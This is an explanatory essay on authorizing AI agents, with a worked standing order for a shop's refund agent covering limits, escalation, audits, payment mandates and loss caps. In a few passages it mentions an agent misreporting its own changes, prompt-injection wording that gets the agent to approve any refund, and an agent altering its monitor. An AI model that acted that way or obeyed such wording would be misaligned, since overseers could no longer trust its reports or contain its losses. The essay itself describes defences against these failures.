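A grant may also need to lapse when the agent is no longer the one the user evaluated. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failing test. The agent may later save untrusted text as a rule for future work, replace a local testing tool with one that uses the internet, or hand the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. If the original permission stays active, the changed agent inherits it.

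They propose that the user fix two things when granting permission. One is a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that the permission can survive. If any other kind of change occurs, the system suspends the permission before the next protected action, however harmless that action may be. The other is a ceiling, $B$, on everything the agent may do. If the system proposes authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent receives

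$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B,$$

which is only the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. The system can reduce authority freely but needs evidence to increase it, and only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. An agent that passes its own tests therefore cannot use the results to obtain powers that the user never approved.

Zhang and Zhang distinguish six kinds of change, which can overlap.

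| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent decides | A new model, instruction or saved memory | Measure the agent again and continue only if the user approved this kind of change |
| What the agent can do | A new tool or login | Recalculate its authority, then reduce it or ask for a new grant |
| Who does the work | A new sub-agent | Give the sub-agent narrower authority for its own task |
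| The stage of the task | Moving from drafting an email to sending it | Require permission to enter the new stage |
| The information it relies on | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Track the source and review the agent's high-impact actions |
| The controls around it | A weaker sandbox or approval rule | Stop until someone outside the agent authorizes the change |

A sensible default would be to suspend hard-to-reverse actions when an agent's model changes and let the agent continue with work that people can easily correct. Reauthorizing the agent after every change would be impractical, because an agent with a memory may change after each conversation. But if its permission continued through every change, an update could replace the model without anyone deciding whether the new one should have the same authority.

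Zhang and Zhang propose a formal model and have not measured how often agents change in ways that matter or how often their rules would interrupt useful work. The guarantee that a changed agent cannot exceed the ceiling holds only if a monitor sees every protected action and the agent cannot alter that monitor.

Before restoring authority, a company could compare the changed agent with the old one on the same cases. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes first measuring how much an agent's behavior varies when the model stays the same. Suppose the old agent reaches a different decision in 2% of cases when the company runs it twice, and the new agent differs from the old one in 9%. The new model probably accounts for most of the 9%, and someone should read the cases where the two agents differ before the new one acts alone.

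Some of the new decisions may be better than the old ones, so the comparison also needs cases with known correct answers. The proposed framework uses these answers together with the agent's own account of its behavior and a second model's assessment. The known answers should count most, because an agent may describe itself as unchanged when its decisions have shifted.

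## A standing order for an AI refund agent, worked through

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to pay small refunds without asking a person each time. Customers write in about a cracked mug or a missing pair of socks, and the agent can read the complaint, look up the order and send the money back. The shop has to decide which refunds the agent may pay on its own and write that down.

### Choosing the class

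Whether a class of actions suits a standing order depends mainly on four things: how much harm one mistake could do (severity), whether anyone can undo it (reversibility), whether a reviewer can tell from records that an action met the rule (checkability), and how many actions the agent will take (volume).

Mistakes in small refunds do little harm and are easy to check. A mistaken $50 refund costs the shop $50, and the shop can usually tell from its own records whether the agent was allowed to pay it. Reversing a refund is harder, because the shop can't simply take money back from a customer's card, but this matters less when the amounts are small. The main danger is volume, because an agent that repeats one error in every case could pay thousands of wrong refunds before anyone noticed.

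*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar way of sorting tasks for hospitals, called an "automation scope of practice". A hospital would divide its work into tasks and assign each to one of four tiers. The last column of the table applies these tiers to the shop.

| Tier | What the AI may do | Clinical example | Shop example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nondelegable | Provide information or options only | Chemotherapy dosing | Responding to a customer's injury |
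| 1: assistive | Draft or summarize for a person to check | Formatting a clinical note | Summarizing a complaint |
| 2: supervised analytic | Make a suggestion that a person must accept first | Flagging a drug interaction | Recommending a $180 refund |
| 3: conditionally delegated | Act within set rules, with audits and escalation | Scheduling routine follow-up | Paying a $32 refund |

The shop's agent would therefore work in several tiers at once, often on the same complaint. Pan and colleagues would move a task to a stricter tier if the data are incomplete, a mistake would be hard to reverse, or the decision affects vulnerable groups. A shop could easily overlook the effect on vulnerable groups. For example, an agent might escalate requests written in imperfect English more often than others, so the shop should compare how long different groups of customers wait for their money.

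The scheme is a proposal without test results, and its criteria don't include volume. A shop would need to add a volume criterion, because a harmless task can become expensive when it is repeated 5,000 times.

### An illustrative order

The order below is only an illustration. A real shop would set the figures from its own sales and past refunds.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service owns this order. The finance controller must also sign it, and either of them can suspend it. |
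| Delegate | The refund agent, using the model version, tools and instructions that passed the shop's tests. |
| Authorized action | Refund up to $50, including tax and shipping, to the original payment method. |
| Conditions | The carrier recorded delivery no more than 30 days before the request. The customer has received no other refund from the agent in the past 90 days. With this refund, the agent's total for the past 24 hours is no more than $2,000. |
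| Exclusions | Claims for more than $50, even if the agent would pay only part; gift cards; orders that the customer has disputed with a bank; accounts under fraud review; any report of injury or danger. |
| Escalation | If records conflict, ask a refund clerk to settle the fact. If a request fails a condition or meets an exclusion, give the clerk the whole decision. Do the same if the customer asks for a person or a check is unavailable. Pay nothing in the meantime, and never reject a request. |
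| Record | For every request, paid or escalated: the order number, amount, customer's reason, result of each check, version of this order, and payment receipt. |
| Review | A clerk approves each of the first 250 refunds and reviews each of the next 1,000 after payment. From then on, a clerk reviews a random 10% every working day. A refund is wrong if it broke a condition, met an exclusion or went to the wrong person. The agent advances only if the clerk finds no wrong refunds. |
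| Expiry | 90 days after signing, or as soon as the shop changes the agent's model, tools or instructions. |
| Stopping rule | The payment software blocks the agent's refunds after one confirmed wrong refund, or if the agent reaches the $2,000 limit two days in a row. Both signers must agree before it restarts. |

The review stages copy the numbers in Utah's agreement with Doctronic but add a pass mark and define what counts as an error.

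### Reasons for the terms

The $50 limit is meant to keep severe complaints from the agent. It applies to the whole claim, so the agent can't settle a $180 complaint by paying $50 now and the rest later. But refund size doesn't fully measure severity. The order also excludes any report of injury, because a person needs to read the complaint if, for example, a $12 drinking glass shattered in someone's hand.

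Refunds are hard to reverse, so the agent may return money only to the original payment method. This prevents someone who takes over a customer's account from sending the refund to another card. The agent also pays nothing while a clerk is deciding, since a late payment is easier to fix than a wrong one.

The agent can check the conditions because they depend on records the customer doesn't write: the carrier's delivery scan, the shop's order history and its payment ledger. "Delivered within 30 days" could mean fast shipping or a recent delivery, so the standing order counts the 30 days from delivery to the refund request.

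Under the order, the agent can issue a refund without deciding whether the mug was really cracked, because that would require judging photographs, which customers can fake. The shop accepts that some customers will lie and limits how much each can gain. With at least 90 days between refunds, one customer can collect at most five in a year, or $250. A person with several accounts could collect more, so the shop should also match customers by payment card.

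The remaining limits control volume. The 30-day window keeps customers who discover a loophole from claiming on years of old orders. If the average refund is $25, the $2,000 daily limit lets the agent issue 80 refunds a day. This limit will sometimes delay refunds to honest customers. A batch of badly packed mugs might produce 150 valid claims in one morning, and about half would have to wait for a clerk.

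The agent is not allowed to reject requests, since a wrongful rejection costs the shop nothing that day and is easy to miss. Sending the requests it would otherwise reject to a clerk takes more work, but it ensures that a faulty agent can delay a refund but not deny it.

The rule about unavailable checks follows a principle in Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group. The report recommends that a system refuse to act whenever it can't verify its authority, even during a network outage. If the carrier's website is down, the agent must hold the request rather than assume the parcel arrived on time.

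Bucci and Lu also point out that someone may revoke authority while an agent is using it, so the rules should settle in advance whether that action may finish. The shop could let a refund go through if the bank accepted it before the block, and mark it in the record, since a refund of $50 or less is not worth trying to recall.

The expiry date makes the signers review the order again and limits the total they can authorize with one signature. The agent could pay at most $180,000 over 90 days, and the finance controller should see that figure before signing.

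### What a fuller authorization would add

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes a longer document for the same purpose, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Its seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its authority, the controls that enforce its limits, the evidence for releasing it, monitoring, and sign-offs. The refund order covers most of this briefly but gives little detail on controls and evidence.

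The section on controls is complete only when a technical control enforces each limit on the agent's authority. For the refund order, the payment software should check the amount, the dates and the running total before any money moves, whatever the agent has concluded. Without those checks, the $50 limit is only an instruction that the model might lose or misread, as Summer Yue's email agent apparently did. The shop would also need a tested way to block the agent.

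The World Economic Forum wants agents tested before launch in a realistic practice environment that includes failed tools and deliberate attacks. It also wants "promotion gates", which specify the results an agent needs before it receives more authority. If the shop later wanted to raise the limit to $100, it would need new test results and new signatures. Without a gate, a manager under pressure during the holiday season could raise the limit without either.

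The profile also includes a register of "consequential events", with an approver, an escalation path and a note on reversibility for each. The refund agent's register could be short, since the agent has only one way to move money. A shop with a single agent doesn't need much more than the order and a page on controls and tests. The longer profile makes more sense for a company with dozens of agents, where managers need to compare them. The profile draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and the World Economic Forum gives no data on whether companies that use it have fewer failures.

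### Three requests, inside, at the edge and outside

Three sample requests show how the order fits Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope, which has four conditions covering the task, the evidence, the method and the agent's authority.

Suppose a customer asks for a $32 refund because a mug arrived cracked. The carrier delivered it 12 days ago, the customer has had no other refund this year, and the agent has paid $640 in refunds in the past 24 hours. The customer clearly wants a refund and not a replacement, so the agent has understood the task. Its evidence comes from current records, it will return the money to the original card, and the amount is within every limit, so it pays the refund and records the result.

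Next, a customer asks for a $48 refund on a lamp, and the carrier's system shows two delivery scans, one from 29 days ago and one from 32 days ago. The order permits the refund if the later date is correct and forbids it if the earlier one is, so the agent asks a clerk which scan is right. If the clerk confirms the 29-day scan, the agent can pay without anyone having to approve the refund.

This request is an edge case because of uncertainty, not because the amount is close to $50. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, the agent asks about a fare increase that is merely near the cap. A refund agent doesn't need to do this, because software can distinguish $49.99 from $50.01, and asking about every large refund would waste the clerk's time.

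For uncertain facts like the lamp's delivery date, the shop could use the version of the envelope with a confidence threshold:

$$\Pr[\text{all four conditions hold}] \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

Here $R(a)$ is the severity of action $a$, and $\alpha$ is the confidence required at that severity. The shop might require 95% for a $10 refund and 99% for a $48 one. If its software estimated a 70% chance that the later scan is correct, the agent would have to ask for either refund.

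In the third request, a customer asks for $180 back for headphones that arrived five days ago. Even if the agent understands the complaint and has excellent evidence, it lacks the authority to pay, so it gives the clerk the whole decision, along with the facts it has gathered. It can add a recommendation, which Pan and colleagues would class as supervised analytic work.

Checking refunds one at a time isn't enough, because each could be acceptable while the total is not. Armesto and Kolb therefore define a separate envelope for a sequence of actions:

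$$D^{*} = \{(a_1,\dots,a_k) : (a_1 \in D_1 \land \dots \land a_k \in D_k) \land G(a_1,\dots,a_k)\}$$

Each action $a_j$ must lie in the envelope $D_j$ that applies when the agent takes it, and the whole sequence must meet the condition $G$. For the refund agent, $G$ includes the $2,000 limit and the 90-day rule. If the agent had already paid $1,980 in the past 24 hours, the $32 mug refund would have to go to a clerk.

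Armesto and Kolb also suggest measuring how much an envelope changes when someone rewords the rules without changing their meaning. The shop could run a similar test by rewording customers' messages. It might take 100 old requests, rewrite each one politely, angrily and with spelling mistakes, and check that the agent makes the same decision for each version of a request.

### Putting the limits in a signed payment mandate

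The shop could also attach some of these limits to the payments themselves. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is now taking over its development. AP2's main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may do. Anyone who checks the signature can tell whether the contents have changed.

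AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how this works when the user is absent. The user first signs an "open" mandate that contains the limits and identifies the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact payment. The companies handling the payment receive both mandates and check that the payment fits the limits. They must do this with ordinary, predictable code, not a language model.

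AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. This approach suits a refund agent because it has to read messages from strangers who want money.

For refunds, the finance controller would sign the open mandate, and the agent would sign a closed one for each payment. The table compares the order's limits with those in AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

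| Limit in the order | Nearest AP2 limit | What the shop would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per refund | Amount range | Nothing |
| $2,000 in 24 hours | Budget | A new mandate every day, because the budget covers a mandate's whole life |
| One refund per customer in 90 days | None | A new type of limit; AP2 restricts how often an agent reuses a mandate, not how often one person receives money |
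| Delivery in the past 30 days | None | A new type of limit and access to the carrier's record |
| Money returns to the buyer | Allowed payees | A new type of mandate, because AP2 defines the payee as a merchant |
| Expiry after 90 days | Expiration time | Nothing |

Even the simplest limit needs testing. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. A programmer who followed the definition would write the $50 limit as 5000, and software that read that number as dollars would allow a $5,000 refund.

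A daily mandate is also slightly weaker than the order's rolling limit, because if the mandate changes at midnight, the agent could pay $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after. Someone has to keep a running total of all refunds. If the shop used two payment companies and each counted only its own refunds, the agent could pay $4,000 a day under a $2,000 limit.

AP2 lets others define new kinds of mandates and limits, so a refund mandate is possible, but payment companies would have to agree to support it. Until then, a company that doesn't recognize the 30-day limit must treat it as unmet, so it would refuse the refund. The shop could then send the request to a person.

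The payment company also returns a signed receipt, which an auditor could use to show which limits applied to each payment. But a valid mandate and receipt don't establish that the customer deserved the refund, so a shop would still need its own audit. For now, the shop's own payment software is also the more practical place to enforce the order.

### What the review stages can detect

A clean record in the first 250 refunds is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the agent's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

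$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 250 refunds without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2%. At 80 refunds a day, that would allow roughly one wrong refund daily, costing at most $50. The shop can accept this, though the same rate would be alarming for an agent that renewed prescriptions for blood thinners. After 1,250 refunds without an error, the limit falls to about 0.24%, or one wrong refund every five days.

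The calculation assumes that a clerk would recognize every wrong refund, that the agent stays the same, and that later requests resemble earlier ones. An agent that passed in a quiet February might do worse in December, when customers return gifts and fraud attempts may increase.

Requiring a perfect record will also fail some good agents. An agent that averages one mistake per 1,000 refunds has a 22% chance of making at least one in its first 250. If that happens, the shop should find the cause and restart the count rather than treat one failure as proof that the agent is useless.

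After the first 1,250 refunds, the clerk sees only a sample, so rare errors become hard to find. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 refunds issued over about four months, at 80 a day, are wrong. A 5% random sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. If the clerk recognizes only four out of five wrong refunds, the chance of catching at least one with a 10% sample drops to about 57%.

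To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the clerk would have to review about 26% of the refunds, or 2,600 cases. At two minutes each, that would take 87 hours to look for errors worth at most $500. The shop would do better to accept a few rare mistakes and use the sample to catch common ones. If 1% of refunds were wrong, even a 5% sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include an error.

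Software can do much of the checking more cheaply. Every night, a short program could compare the day's refunds with the amount limit, the delivery dates and the 90-day rule. The clerk could then concentrate on what the program can't judge, such as whether the agent missed a report of injury. Being able to check every refund, and not just a sample, is a strong reason to write conditions that depend on records.

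The shop should count unnecessary escalations separately from wrong payments. An agent that sent every request to a clerk would never pay a wrong refund, but it wouldn't save any work. Armesto and Kolb define an agent's "false-autonomy rate" as the share of unauthorized actions that it takes without escalating, and its "over-escalation rate" as the share of cases that it escalates needlessly.

### The most the shop can lose

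The daily cap matters most when the audit fails. Suppose that on Friday evening a fraudster finds wording that gets the agent to approve any refund, and nobody notices until Monday evening. If the payment software enforces the cap, the shop can lose at most $6,000 in those three days. Without the cap, 1,000 wrong refunds of $50 in a single hour would cost the shop $50,000.

The $6,000 figure depends on the cap covering any 24-hour period. If the cap reset at midnight, the same three days could include parts of four calendar days, and the loss could reach $8,000. The stopping rule would probably reduce the loss, because the agent would reach its limit two days in a row and the software would block it before Monday.

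The owner can use the same calculation to choose the cap, dividing the largest acceptable loss by the number of days an error might go unnoticed. A shop that could afford to lose only $3,000 would need a cap of $1,000 a day, or it could keep the $2,000 cap and pay someone to check the refunds every day, including weekends.
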